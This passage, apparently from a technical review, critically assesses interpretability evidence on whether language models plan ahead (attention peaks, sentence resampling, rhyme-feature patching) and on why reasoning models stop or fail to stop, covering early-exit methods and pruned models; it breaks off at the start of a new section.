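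Attention could also change from one segment to the next without any planning. New phrases often refer to something mentioned earlier, so even a model that chose one word at a time would attend to more distant text at phrase boundaries. It might do the same wherever the nearby words leave the next token uncertain. Common phrases can make text look planned too, since a model that has written "by the" may add "way" only because the words usually go together. To rule out these explanations, an analyst can compare boundaries between reasoning steps with phrase boundaries inside a step, compare positions with equal next-token entropy, and choose problems whose solutions need unusual wording.

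### The preplan-and-anchor pattern

Li and colleagues base their claim on the two measures described earlier: WAAD, which rises when local heads attend beyond the nearest tokens, and FAI, which is high for tokens that later text attends to. They report a recurring pattern in which the model first attends to earlier text to prepare a phrase (the "preplan") and then, at the same token or the next, writes an "anchor" that later reasoning repeatedly attends to.

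In 70 school mathematics problems solved by Qwen3-4B-Base, 52.53% of FAI peaks fell on or just after a WAAD peak. Shuffling the positions of the FAI peaks reduced the figure to 36.87%. The difference is substantial, but nearly half of the anchors (FAI peaks) had no preplan token (WAAD peak) in the expected place. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B (40.22%, against 30.00% after shuffling) and in general question answering (48.99%, against 36.87%).

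FAI peaks also come just after WAAD peaks more often than just before them. In eight worked examples, 21% to 40% of FAI peaks came one token after a WAAD peak, and 4% to 19% came one token before. But ordinary grammar could produce this order. Many English phrases start with a function word followed by a content word, as in "the price". Local heads may attend further back at the function word, and later text is more likely to refer to the content word. Shuffling the peaks across the whole response removes any effect of phrase structure along with any effect of planning. A fairer baseline would move each FAI peak to the same place in a different phrase.

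Uncertainty is another possible explanation. The average entropy was 0.361 at WAAD peaks and 0.239 across all tokens, and Li and colleagues suggest that high entropy and long look-back may be "two sides of the same coin". In two of the eight examples, more FAI peaks fell on or just after an entropy peak than a WAAD peak (74% against 48%, and 69% against 56%). These shares depend partly on how many peaks each measure has, but anchors may still simply follow uncertain choices.

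FAI is also limited as evidence of planning because it measures attention to text the model has already written. A token can have high FAI even if the model wrote it without any plan, because the text that follows has to stay consistent with it.

### Changing tokens is not changing attention

To test whether anchors matter, Li and colleagues forced the model to replace the token at a chosen position with another of its likely candidates, then let it continue. They compared the content words in the new and original continuations using Jaccard overlap, the number of words in both texts divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI positions. The high-FAI changes had the larger effect in 87% of trials.

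One of their examples shows why this happens. The original response began "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days". Replacing "much", a high-FAI token, with "long" led the model to calculate how many days of yogurt $50 would buy, and it got the answer wrong. Replacing "over", a low-FAI token, with "in" left every later content word the same. Changing "how much" to "how long" changes the question, while "in 30 days" means nearly the same as "over 30 days", so any competent writer continuing from these openings would show the same difference.

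Li and colleagues did not match the high- and low-FAI positions for entropy or for place in the response. Their appendices use entropy to describe WAAD peaks and as an alternative way to choose tokens in training, but not as a control in this comparison. Entropy matters because the leading candidates at an uncertain position often begin different lines of reasoning, while the alternatives at a confident position may be minor variants. Place matters because a change near the end leaves little text that can differ.

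Li and colleagues conclude from this experiment that FAI reflects a capacity that "causally governs" the model's planning. The experiment shows that changing a token can change the later text, and that high-FAI tokens tend to be more influential than low-FAI ones. It does not show that attention to those tokens produces the influence, because the researchers changed the tokens and not the attention mechanism. A direct test would keep "much" in place, block the global heads from attending to it, and compare the effect with that of the same block on an equally uncertain token nearby. Later in the paper, Li and colleagues describe the rhythm more cautiously, as a regularity that is useful for training and not a complete theory of reasoning, and their evidence supports that description.

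### What the training gains add

The training experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem, scores them, and gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. Li and colleagues multiplied this amount by 1.5 for selected tokens, usually the top 40% on some measure. Their "coupled" method also passes part of an anchor's bonus back to the token that introduces the anchor. The table gives final accuracy on Countdown (reaching a target number with arithmetic), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and five mathematics benchmarks.

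| Tokens given extra weight | Countdown | ZebraLogic | Mathematics (8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| Random | 55.0% | 89.3% | 39.6% |
| High entropy | 57.7% | 90.3% | 40.1% |
| Large change in WAAD | 59.9% | 91.4% | 41.3% |
| High FAI | 60.4% | 93.2% | 42.1% |
| Coupled | 63.1% | 93.5% | 43.2% |

On Countdown, choosing tokens by entropy produced about half of the coupled method's gain. That test contained 512 puzzles, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of puzzles alone. On ZebraLogic, giving the extra weight to random tokens produced 5.4 of the 9.6 points gained, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on finding anchors. The mathematics results are the best evidence for the attention measures, since random and high-entropy tokens helped little there. Giving the extra weight to the bottom 40% of tokens instead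 lowered the mathematics average to 32.5%, so the choice of tokens matters.

These gains show that the measures find useful tokens to train on, but they don't show that the model plans. The results by layer also fit poorly with the planning explanation. The peaks align best in the top third of the network, but training with attention from those layers gave a 4B model an average of 36.4%, below the 37.1% it reached with no attention signal. The middle third, where the alignment is weakest, gave 39.2%. If the rhythm made training work, the layers where it is strongest should have helped most. A simple rule that favoured the first content word of each phrase might work as well, and would be a useful baseline to add.

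### Sentences that steer later reasoning

Bogdan and colleagues studied whole sentences, so their work is more relevant to planning in segments. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10 mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. Another language model labelled each sentence by function, such as stating a plan, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt.

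They then generated 100 continuations from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence and $T_i$ the one the model writes in its place when it starts again. The importance of $S_i$ is the difference between the two distributions of final answers, counting only replacements with a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

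Here $A$ is the final answer when the original sentence stays, $A'$ is the answer when the model replaces it, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt scored higher than those that recalled facts or calculated. When the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost certain to appear.

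One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero in the first digit's four bits does not count. The model's expected accuracy fell until sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. In another problem, a sentence stating the plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

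This is good causal evidence that written plans steer later sentences. It does not show that the model had a plan before writing one, because after sentence 13 it could use the proposal in its context. The resampled alternatives suggest that its approach was not yet fixed before that sentence, since some continuations from the same starting point began converting individual digits to binary and others chose decimal conversion. Resampling from successively earlier points could therefore help show when a plan forms. If nearly all continuations take the same approach, the context has already determined it, although this could be because the problem has an obvious approach and not because the model has stored a plan.

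### How far the Thought Anchors methods agree

Receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, attended mostly to sentences that stated plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as estimated by resampling. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads. But the correlation was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of that overlap isn't specific to receiver heads.

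To test attention causally, Bogdan and colleagues blocked every head in every layer from attending to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. Their estimates of which sentences affect which others had a rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The overall correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, because resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects that the block is meant to leave out. These differences may well explain some of the disagreement, but a rank correlation of 0.20 means that one set of ranks accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the other. The methods therefore agree on a general tendency far more than on individual links.

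Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that position affects receiver-head scores, as described earlier, and that blocking all attention to a sentence gives the model an input unlike any it was trained on. They also note that importance estimates become unreliable when few continuations (say, fewer than 10) begin with a sentence that differs in meaning from the original.

The researchers also removed receiver heads while the model solved 32 problems, and compared this with removing other heads from the same layers. Accuracy was 64.1% with no heads removed. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 removed, accuracy was 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the others, and with 512 removed it was 27.7% and 37.3%. Only the last gap was reported as significant ($p = 0.02$). Removing 512 heads takes out more than a quarter of the model's 1,920, and removing that many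 other heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, compared with 36.4 for receiver heads. The result suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but it doesn't establish that they matter because they attend to plans.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

Researchers can use rhyming couplets to look for plans that a model has not written down. The first line constrains the last word of the second, several tokens ahead, and they can easily check whether that word changes. Researchers had already found look-ahead in networks that play board games, including a chess network in 2024, but a language model has no board on which to test future moves.

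*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises experiments published by Anthropic in 2025 that provided causal evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for the natural rhyme at that position and injected those for another word, the new word appeared in the line in 70% of 25 poems. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

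Nainani and colleagues report that suppressing the features for "habit" also changed the words before the rhyme. The experiments are therefore evidence of both forward and backward planning in at least some poems. They don't establish that the model always plans, since Anthropic reported features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

Hanna and Ameisen explain that these feature circuits take the model's attention patterns as given. The circuits can show how a feature affects the output through those patterns, but not why a head attended to one position instead of another. Anthropic's researchers thought that one crucial interaction worked by changing where heads attend, and said their approach could not detect it.

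### Readable in three families, used in one model

Ma and Rui looked for the same kind of planning in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word well, even though that word came eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each family, this probe clearly outperformed one at the next token. The gap grew with model size, most steadily in Gemma-3, where it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

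Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The table shows the results of replacing the activations in all layers, either at the line break or at the last word of the first line.

| Model | Line break replaced | Last word replaced |
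|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

The Qwen and Llama models evidently get the rhyme from the last word when they use it, and the information at the line break has almost no effect. Smaller Gemma models behaved the same way. A researcher who used only the probes would have reported planning in all three families. Ma and Rui also cite *What's the plan?* (2026), which used steering vectors and found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

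In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's activation worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the line break's activation began to have an effect. To find out which heads moved the information, Ma and Rui first replaced one head's output at a time, but no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads together.

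The top three heads had attention weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, but replacing all three had almost no effect. Also replacing the next two heads, which had much lower weights, changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. Path patching, which isolated the route from the rhyme word through these five heads to the line break, changed it in 57%. That is 90% of the effect of replacing the line break's whole activation at the best single layer. Replacing random heads, or heads chosen for their attention to the comma, had no effect.

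The attention ranking helped narrow the search, but it would have been misleading on its own because it would have singled out three heads that are not sufficient by themselves.

The experiment has two main limits as evidence of planning. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and success at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. They also checked only whether the line ended with the new rhyme, so Gemma could have stored "rhyme with fear" at the line break and chosen a word only at the end. To show that Gemma had chosen "appear" in advance, they would need to replace one planned word with another that has the same rhyme and check whether the words before it also changed.

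### Planning one or two words ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning with a shorter task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans ahead to "accountant" should write "an" before it. Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". They found features for the planned word, and setting these to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. When the models had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely. Boosting random features did not help.

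They also checked whether the feature for "accountant" just happened to favour the token "an". When they froze all other features, so that this feature could affect the output only directly, the effect was much weaker. The planned word therefore seems to work partly through other features that promote the right article. This is part of a planning mechanism, although the planning covers only the next word or two.

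Hanna and Ameisen use sentences such as "there is 1 dog left" to answer the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. In these sentences, the planned number determines the choice between "is" and "are", and the verb and number are unlikely to form a unit. The researchers also found that Qwen3 models writing couplets often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

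Nainani and colleagues found no planning when they tested Gemma-2-2B on completing a poem. Features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last token before the rhyme, which fits improvisation.

Jacopin studied the same model and reported "prolepsis", in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to the model's layers, not to an earlier point in the text. In one test, the prompt ended just before the last word of a four-line poem. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it reached 0.457.

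The paper originally presented this as a replication of Anthropic's result. A July 2026 revision corrects the comparison, because Anthropic's effect occurred at the line break and Jacopin's occurred at the final prompt token. In further tests, the line break had no causal effect in these models. The rhyme is the next word after the final token, so the experiment shows how the model chooses a word and gives no evidence that it planned the word in advance.

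The evidence that later layers can't correct the choice is also weak. Injecting a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 of this 26-layer model failed to redirect the output, but injections that late have few layers left to act through. In Jacopin's tests, injecting a feature at layer 16 raised the target word's probability to 160,000 times its baseline, compared with 610 times at layer 25. Jacopin also accepts that resistance to late changes could be a general property of transformers.

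Jacopin identifies certain heads as carrying the decision to the output. In Gemma, one head's attention to the final position fell by 0.046 during the intervention, the largest change among 208 heads. This measurement comes from a single prompt. It shows that the head responded to the injected features, but it doesn't show that the output depends on that response.

### The planning horizon

Even if a model uses information about later text, the information may cover a fixed number of tokens and ignore segments. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead it extends in small transformers that they trained themselves. They compressed the activations for the whole prompt into one of a limited set of codes, $Z_{\text{prompt}}$, and did the same for the model's final state at each later token, $Z_\tau$. They then computed the mutual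 information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, as a share of its highest value:

$$\text{nMI}(\tau) = \frac{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\, Z_\tau)}{\max_n I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\, Z_n)}$$

For sentences from an artificial grammar, this value fell to about a fifth of its starting level within 10 tokens. The result differed when the models had to find a path between two numbered nodes in a network. On short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. The horizon therefore depends on the task, and a result from one kind of text doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

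Mutual information does not show that the model uses the information it holds. The prompt lists all the connections in the network, so it largely determines which paths are correct. An accurate record of the prompt will therefore share information with the answer even if the model has not planned. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

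Their comparison of alternative paths controls for this better. Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations also contained information about the other. With standard training, they contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. Simply storing the list of connections would not obviously favour the unused correct path over the decoy. Replacing the activations and checking whether the model switched paths would show whether it uses this information.

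A model that falls into a repetitive pattern can also look like it is planning, because its later outputs become easier to predict. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models to guess people's heights one after another. Activations predicted guesses a few steps ahead better as the sequences went on, but repetition could explain this without any plan. Each regression also had only 69 sequences for at least 3,584 predictors, so a close fit means little unless it holds for new sequences.

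Comparing couplets whose second lines are about 6 and 12 tokens long could directly test whether Gemma-3-27B plans by the line or a fixed number of tokens ahead. Replacing the activation at the line break should change the ending about equally often at both lengths if the model plans by the line, but less often in the longer lines if it plans a fixed number of tokens ahead.

For reasoning steps, an analyst could replace the activation at the start of a step, force the model to reproduce the original text, and measure how much its prediction for each token changes. Without the forced text, the next step could change just because the model had read a different previous step. If the model had planned the step as a unit, the replacement should affect predictions up to the end of the step and have much less effect after it. A smooth decline across the step boundary would instead suggest that the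 model plans a certain number of tokens ahead.

### The level of claim each result reaches

| Result | Highest level supported | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| WAAD and FAI peaks align (Li and colleagues) | Description | Attention near phrase starts |
| High-FAI tokens have more influence (Li and colleagues) | Prediction from FAI; causal effect of the tokens | Text already written |
| Resampled sentences (Bogdan and colleagues) | Causal effect | Written plans |
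| Receiver-head scores (Bogdan and colleagues) | Weak prediction | Sentences already written |
| Rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Causal effect and part of a mechanism | A word at the end of the next line |
| Probes at the line break (Ma and Rui) | Prediction | A later rhyme |
| Patching in Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Causal effect and part of a mechanism | The sound of a later rhyme |
| Features for planned words (Hanna and Ameisen) | Causal effect and part of a mechanism | The next word or two |
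| Injected rhyme features (Jacopin) | Causal effect | The next word |
| Changes in head attention (Jacopin) | Description | Response to an intervention |
| Shared information in activations (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Description | Later tokens and paths |

The attention pattern from one row and the causal evidence from another do not together show that models plan in segments. Li and colleagues found the rhythmic attention pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. In the Qwen3 family, Ma and Rui found almost no causal effect at the line break in any model up to 32B, and Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning in couplets. Mathematics may require more planning than rhyme does, but the attention pattern is not enough to infer that. Researchers would need to perform the same kind of intervention on mathematical reasoning.

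## Testing why a model stops early

Unlike a plan, a stop is visible in the log, but it can be hard to tell whether the model chose it, because outside software can insert the same stop token. Much of the relevant research studies inserted stops or models that reason for too long, so applying its results to an agent that gave up early requires care.

### Who ended the run

Four kinds of event can end a model's reasoning or an agent's run.

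| Event | Who may have caused it | What to check in the log |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn token in a reply with no tool call | The model | The stop label and the token's probability |
| End-of-think token | The model or an exit method | Whether software inserted the token |
| Call to a final-answer tool | The model, unless the harness required the call | The instructions and tool settings for that turn |
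| Cap on tokens, turns, time or spending | The harness | The limit and the counter at the end of the run |

An end-of-think token looks the same in a transcript whether the model wrote it or something else inserted it, so it is easy to misattribute. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, separate three cases. In a natural exit, the model writes the token. In an early exit, a method that monitors the reasoning inserts it. In a limit exit, the software inserts it because the reasoning has used up its budget. Some of their models often closed their reasoning a second time after an inserted token, but none did so after a natural exit.

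If the log doesn't record who produced a token, the analyst can rerun the model on the text up to that position and read the token's probability. A model very rarely writes a token with a probability of 0.0001, so a value that low suggests that outside software inserted it. A high probability is less conclusive, because an exit method may insert the token where the model was about to write it anyway.

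When a run hits a limit, the analyst can raise the limit and let the run continue. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B four times on each of 30 competition problems, capping each attempt at 16,384 tokens. The cap ended 24 of the 120 attempts. When they let those 24 continue to 65,536 tokens, 20 finished, but none reached the correct answer. The model had not stopped early in any of the 24, and the cap did not keep it from solving the problems.

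Even a stop that the model chose may be partly due to chance, because agents usually sample their tokens. Suppose a model gives a closing message a probability of 0.02 at each of 50 points in a run. The chance that it stops at one of them is $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$, and its attention need not differ at the point where it stops. An analyst can test for this by generating 100 continuations from just before the closing message. If 95 of them stop, something in the context makes stopping likely. If only three stop, the analyst should ask why the model stops even 3% of the time, rather than what was special about that moment.

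### Exit methods and the attention maps behind them

Reasoning costs money, so researchers have built methods that stop it when further reasoning seems unlikely to help. Some of these methods use attention, and their success can look like evidence about why models stop.

In *SyncThink*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded attention while reasoning models wrote their answers. In deeper layers, the answer tokens attended little to individual reasoning tokens and much more to the end-of-think token. Weighting attention by gradients showed almost no direct flow from the reasoning to the answer and a strong flow through the end-of-think token. They conclude that this token compresses the reasoning into a form the model can use to answer.

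Those attention weights are computed at positions after the end-of-think token, so they cannot have influenced the decision to write it. They also don't establish that the token holds a compressed summary. Li, Cai and colleagues also describe the token as an attention sink, but a sink typically contributes little content, whereas a compressed summary would contribute a lot. To help distinguish the two, researchers could replace the activations at that token with those from another problem and check whether the answer changes.

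SyncThink's stopping rule does not use attention weights at all. At each step $t$, the software finds the rank $R_t$ of the end-of-think token among all possible next tokens, along with the entropy $H_t$ of the model's prediction. It inserts the token when

$$R_t \le \lfloor t\, e^{-0.8 H_t} \rfloor$$

At step 1,000 with an entropy of 1, the threshold is 449. The software would then end the reasoning even if 400 other tokens were more likely to come next than the token that ends it, so the model would almost certainly have continued. The threshold also rises with $t$ (up to a limit), so stopping depends partly on how many steps have passed. Giving entropy more weight lowers the threshold, which should make exits rarer, but Li, Cai and colleagues found that it made the outputs shorter, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

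The method does save a lot of computation. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | SyncThink | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.2% (2,141) | 62.0% (671) | 58.9% (378) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75.9% (2,136) | 75.5% (969) | 71.3% (374) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.7% (2,499) | 60.0% (922) | 58.7% (360) |

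The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The Qwen 7B model improved from 30.3% to 38.4%, which Li, Cai and colleagues attribute to less overthinking. The Llama model improved from 24.2% to 33.8%, but it scored 32.8% with no reasoning. Its 24.2% with full reasoning is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that some runs reached the 8,192-token cap without giving an answer. If so, part of the gain comes from answering before the cap.

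*Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) introduces ASAG, a method that infers the state of a model's reasoning from the distribution of attention and adjusts how the model continues. On Qwen3-8B, it raised average accuracy by 3.2% and cut token use by nearly 40%. According to a third-party summary, ASAG combines attention entropy with the model's confidence, and can stop the reasoning, strengthen certain tokens, break out of a trap or let the model continue. To credit attention with the gain, we would need to compare ASAG with a version that uses confidence alone.

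A useful exit signal predicts that more reasoning will not improve the answer, but it may be entirely different from what causes the model to stop on its own, which is whatever raises the probability of its end-of-think token. SyncThink, for example, saves tokens because it exits where the model would have continued. To test whether a signal also causes the model's own stops, researchers would have to change the signal, leave the text alone and measure the probability of the end-of-think token.

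### STOP: a judge added to the model

The path-pruning method STOP gets its signal from parts added to the original model. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) start 64 attempts at the same problem, pause each one after 2,048 tokens and continue only the eight most promising. To score an attempt, they append several special tokens, process them with a small trained adapter and feed the result to a classifier. They kept the original model's weights fixed and trained the added parts to predict how often an unfinished attempt would reach the correct answer, as estimated from 32 continuations.

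On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this selection raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average accuracy from 30.1% to 37.9%. On the 2025 AIME, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy from 71.0% to 75.4%. Total tokens fell by 74% and 72% respectively, but dropping any 56 of the 64 attempts would produce nearly all of that reduction. With the 1.5B model on the 2024 problems, another method that chose attempts by the similarity of their text used 72% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy to 26.3%.

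The adapter contributes much of the useful signal. In a separate comparison on the 2024 problems, a classifier using the model's activations reached 36.7% with the adapter and 31.7% without it. The activations evidently contain some information about whether an attempt will succeed, but extracting more of it takes computation the model doesn't normally perform.

Bi and colleagues also plot which words the added tokens attend to. In a high-scoring attempt, they attended to words that mark a change of direction, such as "don't", and in a low-scoring one, to an answer letter. The paper presents this contrast as confirmation that STOP rewards sound reasoning over premature answers. But an attempt that names an answer early gives the added tokens an answer letter to attend to, whether or not that letter affects the score. Removing the letter or the word "don't" and rescoring the attempt would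 be a better test.

Even a successful test would explain only the classifier's scores. The software ended the discarded attempts because it ranked them outside the top eight, and the model would otherwise have continued them.

### When an inserted token fails to end the reasoning

Koh and colleagues ran the most thorough of these attention experiments, but they studied the opposite of early stopping, in which a model carries on after software closes its reasoning. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B and 14B), Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B on 2,087 problems from five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500, AMC and AIME (both competition problems), and GPQA.

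The experiments used two early-exit methods. DEER prompts for a trial answer each time the model writes "Wait" and exits if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for a trial answer every 256 tokens and exits when three in a row match. Both methods exit by inserting an end-of-think token, and the model then writes its final answer.

Sometimes the model then continued to reason and eventually wrote its own end-of-think token. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination. Averaged over the benchmarks, it happened in 16.3% of cases for R1-Distill-14B with DEER and 28.4% with DynaSoR. For QwQ-32B, the rates were 33.9% with DEER and 22.8% with DynaSoR. The other two models stayed below 3%.

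The text between the two tokens looked like reasoning. It contained almost all the uses of "Wait" and often ended with a final answer in the requested format, which had rarely appeared before the inserted token. The text tended to be longer when the exit had removed more reasoning (correlation 0.67). For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, spurious termination was rare when DEER cut less than a fifth of the reasoning and rose to about 40% when it cut more than nine tenths. These results suggest the model was largely finishing work the software had interrupted.

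Koh and colleagues proposed that later tokens give the inserted token too little attention for it to work as a signal to answer. To test this, they added a number $\alpha$ to its attention score in every layer and head:

$$\tilde s_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha \qquad \text{for all } i > I$$

Here $I$ is the position of the inserted token and $i$ is any later position. The experiments compared this bias with several changes that left the attention calculation alone, with every run starting from the same reasoning text. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks for R1-Distill-14B with DEER.

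| Change | Second end-of-think token | Accuracy | Tokens after the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 |
| Bias of +4 | 3.8% | 75.1% | 667 |
| Bias of −4 | 13.3% | 71.2% | 1,658 |
| Inserted token doubled | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 |
| Answer phrase before the token | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 |
| Second token forbidden | 0.0% | 69.4% | 2,189 |

The positive bias clearly had an effect. The negative bias should have made spurious termination more common, but the average rate fell. That average weights the 30 AIME problems as heavily as the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and on AIME the number of cases fell from eight to three. When all 2,087 problems are weighted equally, the rates are about 8.5% with no bias (178 cases), 1.5% with a bias of +4 (32 cases) and 9.7% with a bias of −4 (about 202 cases). These pooled rates fit the hypothesis.

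AIME answers grew by more than a third under the negative bias, so the model may sometimes have kept reasoning without writing a second token. Forbidding the second token necessarily reduced the rate to zero but made answers longer and less accurate, which shows the problem more clearly. Such experiments therefore need to measure continued reasoning as well as count tokens.

### Controls for the attention bias

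Boosting attention to one token takes attention away from all the others, so Koh and colleagues applied the same bias to three other tokens: the one that opens the reasoning, the one just before the inserted token, and the one ten positions before it. None of these biases clearly reduced spurious termination on MATH-500 or GPQA, and boosting the token just before the inserted one made spurious termination more common. They found the same overall pattern in Qwen3-14B.

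This is good evidence that it matters which token receives the extra attention. However, the control is not perfectly matched, because a bias of 4 raises an attention weight of 0.1% to about 5% but a weight of 5% to about 74%. If the other tokens started with much smaller weights, the bias gave them less extra attention. Choosing a separate bias for each token, so that all gain the same share of attention, would remove this difference.

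Without the bias, spurious termination occurred on 178 problems. With a bias of +4, it still occurred on 26 of those and on six of the other 1,909. A random disturbance would also tend to remove cases from the first group and add them to the second, because all the problems in the first group started as cases and none in the second did. But it would be unlikely to reduce the total from 178 to 32.

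Koh and colleagues describe the bias as selective because it has little effect when the exit already works. But it also shortened many of the answers in the second group. On AMC, for instance, answer length fell from 1,293 tokens to 435. The bias seems to encourage brief answers in general, as well as preventing a return to reasoning.

In the group with spurious termination, the number of correct answers fell from 155 to 135. Koh and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to exits that came too soon, since the extra reasoning had partly made up for what DEER removed. Forcing the model to stop in those cases made its answers worse.

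The bias worked less well in QwQ-32B. At +2, the rate with DEER fell from 33.9% to 28.0%, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.1%. The smaller bias explains only part of this, because even at +4, between 25% and 57% of QwQ's spurious cases remained, depending on the benchmark, compared with 5% to 22% for R1-Distill-14B. QwQ also wrote a second end-of-think token 60.3% of the time when the software skipped the reasoning phase. Koh and colleagues therefore suspect that QwQ learned this behavior in training and that attention to the token has little effect on it.

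The answer phrase, "Based on the reasoning up until now, I will now present my final answer", nearly eliminated spurious termination without any change to the attention calculation, which suggests another possible explanation. Models often state their answer before a natural exit, but an inserted token usually comes before they have done so. The model may continue because the text before the token looks unfinished, and extra attention to the token may outweigh that cue. The two explanations are compatible, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes in ordinary runs. Testing a bias no larger than the natural difference in attention between successful and failed exits would help to settle this.

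The experiment tests why a model sometimes fails to stop after a forced exit. It doesn't explain early stopping, because the bias in the formula applies only at positions after the inserted token and so cannot affect whether a model writes that token.

### Pruned models that reason but do not stop

Nguyen and colleagues looked for a stopping signal inside pruned models, in which developers have set a large share of the weights to zero to make the models cheaper to run. They compared versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 50% and 60% of the weights set to zero on hard MATH-500 problems that the original model had solved. The share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

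To test whether pruning had damaged a model's ability to stop, researchers fed the original model's successful reasoning to pruned versions. On AIME problems, at the point where the original model had stopped, the end-of-think token had an average probability of 0.998 with half the weights removed, 0.957 with 60% removed, and only 0.036 with 70% removed. They conclude that moderate pruning leaves the stopping signal largely intact, and that the models mostly fail to reach the point where it applies.

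The replay supports a narrower conclusion because the replayed text already contains everything the original model wrote before stopping, possibly including a sentence that states the final answer. A pruned model could predict the end-of-think token from that sentence alone. The comparison positions were all more than 50 tokens earlier, so they don't rule this out. Measuring the probability that the model begins the concluding paragraph would test the decision to stop more directly.

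Left to write their own text, the pruned models tended to loop. The researchers compared two possible next paragraphs at points where the original model had reconsidered its work. One repeated the previous paragraph and the other added something new. They calculated the difference in log probability over the first 32 tokens:

$$\Delta_{\text{cyc}} = \log p(\text{repeat}) - \log p(\text{new})$$

On AIME, new text remained more likely than repetitive text on average, but the margin shrank from 15.3 in the original 7B model to 9.6 with 60% of the weights removed and 5.0 with 70% removed. The model with 60% removed was also more likely to keep repeating itself once it started. One repetitive paragraph followed another with a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.03 in the original.

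### A stopping direction and its shuffled-label control

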